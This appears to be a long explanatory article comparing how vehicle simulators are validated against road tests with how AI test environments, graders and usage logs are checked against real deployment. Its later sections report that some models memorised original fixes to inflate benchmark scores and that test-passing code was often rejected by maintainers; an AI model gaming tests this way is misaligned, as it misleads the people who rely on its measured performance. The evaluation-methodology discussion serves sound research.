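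The known causes of the mismatch support the limit better. In hard cornering, weight shifts to the outer wheels, and a tyre's grip does not grow in proportion to its load. The tyre model used data for only two loads and interpolated linearly between them. Salaani and colleagues expected this to cause errors above about 0.5 g. The real truck also slowed in the hardest turns, but the simulated truck, with its generic engine, kept its speed.

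The real truck handled left and right turns differently. In left turns, its lateral acceleration levelled off smoothly. In right turns, it fell suddenly from about 0.5 g while the yaw rate rose sharply, as the truck spun inwards. The simulated truck was symmetrical and did not spin in either direction. Uneven loading is one possible cause. The real truck's left front wheel carried 2,168 kg and its right front wheel 1,877 kg, but the model put 2,022 kg on each. The team could not determine the cause because they had not measured the suspension.

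The error distribution up to 0.5 g did not predict the spin, and right turns even scored better than left turns in that range. Good agreement in moderate conditions did not show in which direction the truck would become dangerous, which is probably the most important thing to get right in a simulator meant to test stability control.

All of this also comes from a single truck. *Research methodology for a new validation concept in vehicle dynamics* argues that weaknesses in current validation methods lead to mistrust of simulation results, and proposes statistical tests that use more than one vehicle's measurements. Two trucks of the same model can differ in their tyres, wear and load. If their measurements differ by 5%, a simulator that matches one truck to within 1% may not match the other.

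### Percentage limits at chosen points

For sudden manoeuvres, ISO compares selected values instead of whole curves. ISO 19365 (2016) covers the sine-with-dwell test, which engineers use to check electronic stability control. A robot swings the steering wheel to one side and then to the other, holds it there for half a second and returns it to the centre. Each run uses a larger steering angle than the last. According to Salaani and colleagues, the permitted difference ranges from 15% for the first peak in yaw rate to 25% for the second. A wider limit makes sense for the second peak because it depends on everything that happened during the first, including any braking by the stability control.

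A simulator has to pass the steady cornering test before engineers consider it for this test. AI evaluators could likewise compare single replies with real ones before validating whole conversations. If the single replies differ, a match in the final outcome is probably a coincidence.

A 2015 draft of the standard warned that the relationship between a car's handling and its ability to avoid accidents was not well enough understood, and that any regulatory use of the tests would require proven correlation between their results and accident statistics. The introduction to the published version no longer includes this warning. It says only that the test covers a small part of a vehicle's handling, so the validation is meaningful only for an equally small part of its behaviour.

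ISO has since extended the percentage method. ISO (2021), in standard 22140, applies it to other quick steering inputs and lets the parties involved agree on different tolerances. A draft from ISO (2025), numbered 23985, covers gentle weaving at 100 km/h. It lists 21 values, such as steering friction and the delay before the car starts to turn, and allows an error of 15% for each:

error in per cent = |simulated value − measured value| ÷ |simulated value| × 100

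Dividing by the simulated value is unusual, but ISO does it because that value has no measurement noise and so gives a more stable result. This also means a simulator may predict up to 17.6% more than the real value but only 13% less. In one of ISO's worked examples, the car's yaw response lagged the steering by 0.078 seconds and the simulated lag was 0.067 seconds. The simulator fails with an error of 16.4% by ISO's formula, but it would pass with an error of 14.1% if the engineers divided by the measured lag.

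With errors of this size, the choice of denominator changes the result only in borderline cases. It matters much more for AI failure rates. The worst forecast mentioned earlier from Williams and colleagues was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. The error is 95% relative to the real rate and almost 2,000% relative to the forecast. If the forecast had been 35.2 and the real rate 1.7, the two percentages would be swapped. It is clearer to say that the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21.

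In the same worked example, the simulator falls outside the 15% limit for six of the 21 values. ISO then lets the engineers either improve the model or justify a wider tolerance based on its intended use. There can be good reasons for a wider tolerance, but engineers can easily find reasons after seeing the result. Kutluay's rule is safer because it has them write down the largest acceptable error before building the model.

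The standards also differ on which cars a result applies to. Under the published ones, testing one car also validates the simulator for variants of that car, such as a version with different springs. The 2025 draft does not cover extending a result to further variants. AI developers face this question with every release, because they want a comparison made with one model to hold for the next.

### A human driver and a simulated one

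In the tests so far, the simulated truck received the same kind of steering as the real one. In the J-turn, both trucks were steered in response to the road. The course was a short straight followed by a curve with a radius of 45.7 metres, in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A test driver took the real truck through it at increasing speeds. In the simulator, a path-following program steered towards the centre of the lane and a speed controller held the speed constant. Both trucks ran without stability control.

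Salaani and colleagues obtained these peak values in left turns:

| Entry speed | Steering, human | Steering, simulated | Lateral acceleration, real | Lateral acceleration, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6 km/h | 120° | 135° | 4.4 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 54.7 km/h | 119° | 155° | 5.6 m/s² | 5.2 m/s² |
| 61.2 km/h | 150° | 250° | 6.9 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² |
| 62.6 km/h | 124° | 700° | 6.7 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |

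At 62.6 km/h, the simulated driver turned the wheel almost two full turns and still left the lane, while the human driver stayed in it even at 64.8 km/h. The same thing happened in right turns at 63 km/h.

Comparing outcomes cannot show what went wrong, because the outcome depends on the truck model, the speed controller and the simulated driver together. Following the curve at 62.6 km/h requires a lateral acceleration (speed² ÷ radius) of 6.6 m/s². The simulated truck reached only 6.3 m/s², so it could not hold the centre line at that speed. The simulated tyres may have had too little grip. But the real truck also lost speed in the curve, which made the turn easier, while the simulated speed controller acted to maintain speed. The path-following program also kept adding steering as the truck ran wide, although a larger angle does not help a front tyre that is already sliding. An experienced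 driver would have steered differently.

The team accepted the simulator for speeds up to 55 km/h, but judged the match only by eye. At 54.7 km/h, the simulated driver still turned the steering wheel 30% further than the human. The team concluded that an objective closed-loop comparison is impossible unless the simulated driver copies the test driver's behaviour.

This is right for comparing two curves moment by moment. If the drivers steer differently, the trucks should move differently, and even a perfect truck model would fail the comparison. But the engineers could have tested the truck model alone by feeding the recorded human steering and speed into the simulator, as ISO 22140 requires for other manoeuvres. They could then have given the simulated driver the same view of the road as the human and compared how the two steered.

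That conclusion is too strict for questions about frequency. To find out how often trucks leave this lane at 62 km/h, an engineer can compare the rate for many human drivers with the rate for simulated drivers who vary in the same way, without copying any individual driver. Most questions about AI agents also concern frequency, since a company cares more about the share of customers who get a wrong refund than about reproducing any single conversation. But comparing rates requires many real drivers or customers, and the J-turn study had one test driver, who made a single run at each speed.

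### Matching the stopping distance but not the braking

The braking tests produced the closest match in the study. Salaani and colleagues corrected each stopping distance to the nominal speed because the entry speeds varied slightly. From 97 km/h, the real truck stopped in 74.1 metres on average and the simulated one in 73.3. From 48 km/h, the figures were 15.8 and 15.7 metres.

The deceleration matched much less closely. To cover 95% of the points, the error limit had to be 1.4 m/s² for the faster stops and 2.1 m/s² for the slower ones. The real truck's steady deceleration was about 5.2 and 7.0 m/s² respectively, so these errors are roughly 30%. Most of the mismatch in the slower stops came in the first second, when air pressure was building up in the brakes. The pressure rose sooner on the test bench, which had an older brake controller than the truck and different lengths of air line.

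A short error in deceleration has little effect on distance, because the truck's speed changes only gradually. The team illustrates the relationship with a formula which, without one very small term, is:

stopping distance ≈ speed × rise time ÷ 2 + speed² ÷ (2 × steady deceleration)

In the slower stops, the real truck's brakes took an average of 0.61 seconds to reach full force (the rise time), while the simulated truck's took 0.40 seconds, which shortens the simulated stop by about 1.4 metres. But once the brakes were fully on, the simulated truck decelerated at 6.6 m/s² and the real one at 7.0 m/s², which lengthens the simulated stop by about 0.7 metres. The two errors partly cancel, and the adjusted brake torque may have contributed, since the team chose it to bring the simulated stops closer to the real ones.

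The scatter in the faster stops also made the test easy to pass. The six distances had a standard deviation of 4.8 metres, so the 95% interval for their mean runs from about 69 to 79 metres. A simulator that predicted 70 metres would have passed too. The Federal Highway Administration's *Appendix B* (2004), part of a guide to traffic simulation, shows how to calculate the number of repeats needed from the standard deviation, the confidence level and the desired interval length. For the truck, estimating the mean to within 2 metres would take about 25 stops.

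More stops might not have helped, because the stopping distances may have been drifting. The first two were 78.4 and 81.5 metres, and each of the next four was shorter than the one before, down to 69.2. If the team listed the runs in the order it drove them, the brakes or tyres were changing during the test. The average of 74.1 metres, and its close match with the simulator, would then depend partly on how many stops the team made.

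Salaani and colleagues accept the simulator for stopping distance and speed, but only to a limited extent for deceleration. They also warn against using it to judge passenger comfort, which depends on how abruptly the deceleration changes. The first second of braking matters to someone designing a system that has to react within that second, but an engineer who asks only whether the truck will stop before an obstacle can ignore it.

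The same distinction applies to a simulated customer-support desk. Its overall rate of correct refunds may match the real desk's even though simulated customers answer every question immediately and real ones need several reminders. The company could use the simulation to predict that rate, but not how long customers wait or how many give up. It has to decide which of these it wants to predict and compare that quantity directly with real records.

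The truck results do not extend to gentler braking, which the team did not test, or to braking in a curve. A tyre that is using most of its grip to turn has little left for braking. Salaani and colleagues therefore caution that a simulator may be accurate for steering and braking separately but inaccurate when a driver does both at once.

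## When a simulation may replace a road test

A simulator replaces road tests only if engineers use it for manoeuvres or cars they have not tested. They then need a reason to expect it to be as accurate in those cases as in the ones they measured. Regulators have written rules about how far beyond their road tests manufacturers may rely on simulation, first for electronic stability control and, in 2026, for self-driving vehicles.

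### The limits of a simulator's domain of validity

To describe a vehicle simulator's domain of validity, engineers have to specify how hard the car was cornering and braking at the same time, how quickly the inputs changed and which outputs they compared.

On a graph with cornering acceleration on one axis and braking acceleration on the other, Salaani and colleagues' steering tests lie close to the cornering axis, where the simulation and the test truck agreed only up to about 0.5 g. Their straight-line stops lie on the braking axis. They ran almost no tests of a truck braking in a bend, which would fall between the two axes.

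Success along both axes says little about the space between them because a tyre has one supply of grip for both tasks. A common approximation is:

braking² + cornering² ≤ grip²

A car whose tyres can accelerate it by up to 9 m/s² in any direction can brake at no more than √(81 − 36) = 6.7 m/s² while cornering at 6 m/s². If a simulator gave the tyres separate limits of 9 m/s² for braking and for cornering, it would match the real car's limits exactly in a straight-line stop and in a turn without braking. But it would allow braking at 9 m/s² in the bend, a third too much, and further straight-line stops would never reveal the mistake. Braking in a bend also shifts weight off the rear wheels, which can make a car spin.

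Steering speed also matters, because a slow test can miss errors in the simulator. In the truck's slow test, the steering wheel turned at 13.5 degrees per second. UN Regulation 140, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 88/00 Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (2017) reprints in full, sets the steering in the sine-with-dwell test at 0.7 cycles per second. If the wheel swings 270 degrees to each side, its top speed is 2π × 0.7 × 270, or almost 1,190 degrees per second. Slow steering gives the tyre forces time to settle, so a simulator can match the car even if it models the shock absorbers or the resistance to rotation wrongly, but those errors affect the result in the faster test.

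Engineers must also name the output, since the truck simulator predicted stopping distance well and deceleration poorly in the same stops.

### Road-testing one car and simulating its variants

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to keep a car from spinning or running wide. From 2012, new cars sold in the European Union needed it and had to pass the sine-with-dwell test. Carmakers sell each model in many combinations of body, engine and tyres. *Simulation-based Certification of ESC Systems for Passenger Vehicles in Europe* (Hahn, Holzmann and colleagues, 2012) warned that this would mean an enormous amount of testing. The UN braking rules therefore allowed simulation backed by road tests. For passenger cars, these provisions moved from Regulation 13-H to Regulation 140 in 2017.

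The road test first measures A, the steering-wheel angle that produces 0.3 g of lateral acceleration at 80 km/h. A steering robot then performs the sine-with-dwell manoeuvre while the car coasts at that speed. The first run uses an angle of 1.5 × A, and each later run adds 0.5 × A. The last run uses 270 degrees or 6.5 × A, whichever is larger, but never more than 300 degrees. If A is 30 degrees, there are 16 runs in each direction.

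The car has to meet three criteria:

- One second after the steering ends, its yaw rate is at most 35% of the peak it reached after the steering reversed.
- After 1.75 seconds, its yaw rate is at most 20% of that peak.
- In the runs with larger steering angles, it has moved at least 1.83 metres sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering began (1.52 metres for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes).

The third criterion rules out a system that keeps the car stable by hardly letting it turn.

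The manufacturer then simulates the same manoeuvres and compares the results with the road test. The simulation may use either a software model of the stability control or the real electronic control unit connected to a simulated car. After validating the simulator, the manufacturer changes the parameters that differ in a variant, repeats the manoeuvres in simulation and applies the same three criteria.

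The validation requirement is vague. The regulation requires the simulator's output to be "comparable" to the road test, judged by when the stability control activates and the order in which it acts, but gives no numerical tolerance. Longitudinal acceleration and sideslip are optional in the comparison, so a validated simulator may still model braking incorrectly. The test report must include road results with the stability control on and off. This is a good requirement because the stability control corrects the car's path when it is on, which can hide errors in the simulated tyres.

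The missing tolerance matters most for variants that barely pass in simulation. If the true value of the first yaw-rate percentage can be up to 1.15 times the simulator's prediction, a prediction of 20% means at most 23% on the road, which still passes. A prediction of 33% could mean 38%, which fails. To be sure of passing, the manufacturer would need a prediction of about 30% or less. Regulation 140 requires no such margin.

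The regulation limits which cars count as variants. They must belong to the same vehicle type, so they cannot differ essentially in features that significantly affect the stability control, such as maximum mass, centre of gravity, distance between axles, tyre size or brake design. A different stability control design also makes a new type, which needs its own road test. The regulation does not define "significantly" in numbers.

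Even for a modest change, engineers need to know that each part of the model is right. If a wrong spring stiffness cancels a wrong tyre value in the tested car, the errors may no longer cancel in a variant with different springs. Hahn and colleagues, working on a project at General Motors Europe, compared their model with measurements in several steps so that they understood every component before changing its parameters. General Motors stood to save a great deal of testing, but checking each component is still the right way to justify extending the model to untested variants.

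The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires manufacturers to report any change to a simulation's mathematical model or software that is likely to invalidate the validation report. The approval authority can then require a new validation.

### Judging the simulator and the people who use it

Driver assistance that steers and controls speed is harder to simulate because the simulator has to reproduce what cameras and radar detect and how other road users move, as well as how the car responds. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that hosts international vehicle rules, covers such systems when the driver remains responsible. Its fifth annex sets out a credibility assessment for the toolchain, the full set of simulation programs that a manufacturer uses together.

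The assessment covers what the toolchain can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and code are sound, how much skill it requires and whether it suits the purpose. The manufacturer collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook":

| Subject | What the manufacturer should document |
|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose, assumptions, limitations and the conditions covered |
| Data | Origin and quality of the measurements, and how engineers used them for calibration |
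| Verification | Checks for coding errors, numerical errors and unrealistic behaviour |
| Sensitivity | Which parameters affect the results most |
| Validation | Scenarios, quantities compared, and why the tolerance is acceptable |
| Uncertainty | How errors in the inputs, parameters and model structure affect the results |
| Management | Which software version produced each result, and the team's training |

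The annex consists mostly of recommendations and lets the manufacturer set the tolerance. But it includes a safety margin, which Regulation 140 lacks, so that the more uncertain a simulated result is, the further it should stay from the limit. If a model contains random elements, the manufacturer should state how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. AI developers could do the same with simulated users by saving the random settings and model version used for each conversation.

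The hardest recommendation to meet is that the validation scenarios should give confidence that the toolchain will perform equally well in scenarios nobody has compared with reality. Under the annex, manufacturers should cover the system's operating range as fully as possible, but it contains no method for calculating whether they have covered enough.

An assessor audits the handbook and may test the complete toolchain. If the simulation does not reproduce the physical results well enough, the difference has to be explained, and the assessor can ask for the simulated or physical tests to be repeated. On the test track, assessors start with a basic scenario and then vary it. For example, a dummy pedestrian first stands in the car's path, facing away. Later tests change the dummy's size, direction or position, or the car's speed, to check that the system does not unreasonably change its response.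 The approval authority also chooses a route on public roads that includes conditions close to the system's limits. If a relevant situation does not occur during the drive, the manufacturer supplies evidence from its own validation.

After approval, the manufacturer monitors the system in use. UNECE defines the most serious events precisely enough that they can be counted. They are collisions that happen with the system switched on and either cause an injury requiring medical help or set off an airbag or similar protection. Monitoring can reveal failures in situations that neither the simulation nor the road tests included, but only after the cars are on the road.

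### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for systems that do all the driving. They rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

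The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and trials on real roads as the evidence. According to UN News, each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data for later oversight, so investigators can compare what happened with the predictions in the safety case.

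UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises a June amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also required them to estimate numerical errors and explain discrepancies between simulated and real results, but set no minimum level of realism. London works for a company that sells driving simulators, but this description fits the approach of Regulation 171.

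Officials are still working out how assessors should check the evidence. SAE, an engineering society, and the European Commission have each made a proposal for the official guidance, both titled *ADS* (2026). SAE's version would let assessors ask for scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and vary the conditions, even beyond those the system is designed for. The Commission's version would let them run confirmatory tests in simulation, within the toolchain's scope. Such a test can show that the manufacturer left out an awkward scenario. But a test run in the manufacturer's own simulator will repeat any error in that simulator, so it cannot replace a physical test.

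The rules exist in two legal forms. The first is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the June vote.

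The second form is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States is a party. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for it on 24 June and three abstained, according to the session records in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country starts its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot adopt it. The European Union already has its own approval rule for fully automated vehicles, with criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains.

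### Is a new language model a variant?

Engineers can extend a result from one car to another because a few measurable quantities, such as mass and tyre size, largely determine how the two differ, and known equations relate those quantities to a car's motion. A language model has billions of internal parameters, and nobody has equations that predict how changing them would affect an outcome such as the number of wrong refunds.

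Under Regulation 140, a vehicle with redesigned stability control is a new type rather than a variant. An AI model corresponds to the stability control in this comparison, so a newly trained model would also count as a new type. A developer who followed the same rule would compare the test environment with real use again after each new model.

That may be too strict, because an AI test runs the real model in artificial surroundings, much like connecting a real control unit to a simulated car. The developer doesn't have to calculate how the new model will behave, but does need to know whether the surroundings are still accurate when the new model acts in them.

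An environment that is accurate enough for one agent may not be accurate enough for the next. Suppose a customer-support agent asks a clarifying question in 10% of conversations. Simulated customers always give a useful answer, but real customers do so only 60% of the time, and the agent fails when they don't. If everything else is accurate, the test overstates the agent's success rate by 10% × 40%, or 4 percentage points. The company accepts this error. Its next agent asks a question in half of all conversations, so the same environment overstates its success rate by 20 points.

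This suggests some things a company could record while comparing the old agent's test results with real use, such as how often the agent asks questions, how long its conversations last, which tools it uses and how many tokens it processes. The company could then check whether the new agent stays within the same ranges. In the example, the jump from 10% to 50% would be a reason to repeat the comparison.

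Folkerts and colleagues found that scores in cybersecurity tests rise logarithmically with the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the score. An evaluator could use this rough formula to correct for a small budget, but only within the range of budgets that the researchers tested.

The list of axes will probably be incomplete. Vehicle engineers know from physics that speed and grip matter, whereas AI evaluators must guess which features of a conversation affect their test's accuracy. A new agent could stay within every measured range but write in a colder tone, which might make real customers give up sooner while simulated ones carry on. Combinations are also a problem, as they are when a car brakes in a bend. An environment that is accurate for long conversations and for angry customers may be inaccurate for long conversations with angry customers.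 Only comparisons across several releases, such as the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, can show how well an environment's accuracy carries over to new models.

### Small changes to an AI test

A developer may also keep the model and change only its instructions or tools. That looks more like a car variant, but a small change in text does not always produce a small change in behaviour. Adding 20 kg to a car usually changes its cornering slightly, whereas a language model may answer a question differently because someone reworded it or reordered the options.

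In the *WorkWorlds* experiment, the choice of company documents changed the pass rate by almost nine points. A five-point difference between two agents tested with different documents is therefore weak evidence of which is better. The documents differed in substance, so the result doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone.

To measure the effect of irrelevant changes, evaluators can carry out the kind of sensitivity analysis that Regulation 171 recommends. They reword the task, rename files or change the customer's name, while leaving the correct outcome the same. They also need enough trials to separate the effect from run-to-run scatter. Suppose an agent passes 70% of trials with one wording and 62% with another. With 100 independent trials of each, the standard error of the difference is:

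√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) = 0.067

The 8-point difference is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 trials of each, the same difference would be almost four standard errors, and the wording would be the likely cause.

If wording does matter, running one prompt many times gives a misleadingly precise score. With k wordings and n trials of each, the variance of the average score is approximately:

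variance between wordings ÷ k + variance between trials ÷ (k × n)

Suppose the pass rate averages 70% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between them. A thousand trials of one wording give a standard error of about 6.2 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Splitting the thousand trials evenly among twenty wordings lowers the standard error to about 2 points. This assumes that the evaluators drew the wordings at random from those that real users write. If they invented the wordings, the average may still be far from the pass rate in deployment.

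## What can be measured when an AI system is in use

The closest equivalent to a test car's sensor data is the log that a developer keeps while people use an AI system. A log can cover millions of conversations, none of which has to be staged. But it records text and commands rather than direct measurements such as yaw rate and acceleration, so someone has to decide which entries count as failures. Much of what happens afterwards is also never logged.

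### Records and their gaps

For a customer-support agent, the useful records would include these:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The customer's request and the agent's replies | What the customer did next |
| Tool calls | The commands the agent sent, such as a refund | Whether the refund was justified |
| Reasoning text | Steps the model wrote down before acting | Influences the model did not write down |
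| User reports | Failures that bothered someone enough to complain | Failures that nobody noticed or minded |
| Later outcomes | Reversed refunds, repeated complaints | The cause, if a person also worked on the case |

User reports can be badly skewed. When an AI agent issues refunds, a customer who gets too little complains, but one who gets too much usually keeps quiet. If the agent makes both mistakes equally often, someone relying on complaints would think that nearly all its errors were underpayments.

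The records may also be split between companies. A customer support company usually reaches the model through an API, which connects its software to the developer's servers. The developer can log the model's command to issue a refund, but only the support company can find out whether the customer deserved one.

Privacy rules further limit what can be measured. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study how people use its Claude models, a pilot it describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the samples excluded all business accounts and all API customers, so a support agent that a company runs through the API would not have appeared. For the coding agent Claude Code, the samples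 included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

### Two ways of measuring real use

The pilot used Anthropic Insights, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced as *Clio*. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant disagreed with the user. The system counts the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, which Claude describes. Researchers get the descriptions and counts but never the conversations. The Stanford group, for example, found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in more than half of the conversations.

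To protect users, the system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, which makes it less suitable for studying rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, and Claude might describe those 25 cases differently enough to split them among clusters too small to keep. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially, which will protect users better but hide more rare events.

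Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers API customers. It reports on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude judged each one from the surrounding text. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

These are shares of tool calls, so an agent that makes more calls counts for more. If two agents do the same number of tasks, but one needs 98 calls per task and the other needs 2, the first makes up 98% of the sample. Anthropic also had no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, so it could not follow a task from beginning to end. It could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or whether a person reviewed the work later.

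It also could not distinguish real use from testing. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions in the sample, including apparent data theft, came from security evaluations. Anyone who validated a test against such a sample would partly be comparing it with other tests.

Claude Code's logs contain whole sessions, so they can be used to measure the length of its turns, the periods in which it works without stopping. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, so changes in users and the product probably contributed. A comparison between a test and real use can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

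Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%, even though they also used automatic approval more often. A test environment whose simulated user never interrupts would omit a factor that affects the result.

### The grader as a sensor

A grader that searches a log for failures makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Together they determine the rate that the evaluator sees:

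observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

If an AI system misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% catches 9 of the 10 failures. It also wrongly flags about 10 of the other 99,990 conversations. The evaluator therefore sees about 19 flagged conversations, and about half of them are false positives.

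The same grader would work very well on a test of difficult prompts. If the system fails on 10% of those, the grader flags 9,000 real failures and 9 false ones per 100,000 answers. So accuracy in the test environment doesn't show that the grader is accurate enough for deployment, where failures are much rarer.

False positives also hide improvement. If the next model misbehaves half as often, the observed rate falls from 19 to about 14.5 per 100,000, a drop of only 24%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this:

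true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

But when failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the estimated false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.01% but the evaluator believes it is 0.015%, the formula gives 4.4 failures per 100,000 conversations instead of 10. Measuring such a small rate directly would mean checking tens of thousands of harmless conversations by hand.

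Having people read only what the grader flags takes much less work. In a million conversations, the grader would flag about 190, and the readers would confirm about 90 of them as failures. This removes the false positives but does not reveal the failures the grader missed. To estimate those, the evaluator can insert known failures into the log and count how many the grader finds, much as the Taurus team checked its distance sensor on a course of known length. The inserted failures have to resemble real ones, or the estimate of sensitivity will be wrong.

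Privacy can prevent researchers from checking a grader's answers by hand. Researchers in the pilot could not read the Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. A grader's error rates, like a simulator's accuracy, hold only under conditions similar to those in which they were measured.

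Anthropic checked some of Claude's labels by hand in its study of agents. When Claude labelled a tool call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes labelled calls as having a human involved when there was none. The figure of 73% for calls with human involvement is therefore an upper bound. If Claude mislabelled, say, 20% of the calls without a human and labelled all the others correctly, the true share would be (0.73 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 66%.

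Anthropic warns against using the open-ended clusters to estimate how common harms are. The instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly, and if a question is worded as though every conversation contains a problem, Claude will report one in each. In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description, but that check covered only conversation topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour. Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed categories to estimate prevalence, but the categories still need measured error rates before anyone can use them to validate a test.

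### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Even a grader that applies its own standard without error may measure something other than what matters in use. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies automated tests that it cannot see. In real projects, maintainers also review a change before they merge it into the official code.

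METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and took part in Anthropic's pilot, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes meant to solve 95 problems. It did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was badly written, and others because they broke something else or did not solve the problem.

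METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. This variation in real-world judgement is the equivalent of run-to-run scatter in a test car. To adjust for it, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

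The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which METR's error margins do not include. Dividing a raw merge rate of 34% by the baseline gives 50%, but the result could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap, but it leaves the gap's exact size unclear. The gap also varied from 18 points in one project to 43 in another. Two of the three projects had only one reviewer each, so nobody can separate those projects' standards from their reviewers'.

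METR also estimated how long a task (in human working time) each model could complete half the time:

| Model | By automated tests | By maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable, so the order in the right-hand column could easily change. But METR also found that GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models, and the tests do not measure code quality. A benchmark that ignores it can rank models incorrectly, as well as misjudge how well they perform.

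The study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. The newest model dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The reviews were hypothetical and concerned old problems, and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. The reviews are still closer to deployment than the tests are, but a full comparison would require following changes through revision and into a working project.

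### Tests that reject correct code

The automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
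- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier put the share at 5 to 10%.

METR's results seem to contradict this, but they are weak evidence that wrongful rejections are rare. METR's maintainers looked at some changes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 problems, and the problems were not a random sample. The maintainers also asked whether a particular change was good enough to merge, while the engineers in OpenAI's audit asked whether a problem's tests were fair. These questions can have different answers, because a change can fail an unfair test and still be bad code.

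OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had each memorised details of the original fix for some problems and could reproduce them, sometimes word for word. Memorised answers raise a test score but don't help a user whose bug is new. Tests that ignore code quality also raise the score, while unfair tests lower it, so these errors can partly cancel out, as errors in a vehicle simulator can.

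OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken, based on an audit that combined AI agents with human engineers. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review did so in only 4.1%.

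### What outside evaluators can see

People outside an AI company can run its public models and collect reports of failures. They usually can't calculate a failure rate, because they don't know how many conversations took place. Public collections of chats contain a known number of conversations, but Anthropic notes that they include more casual use than its own traffic.

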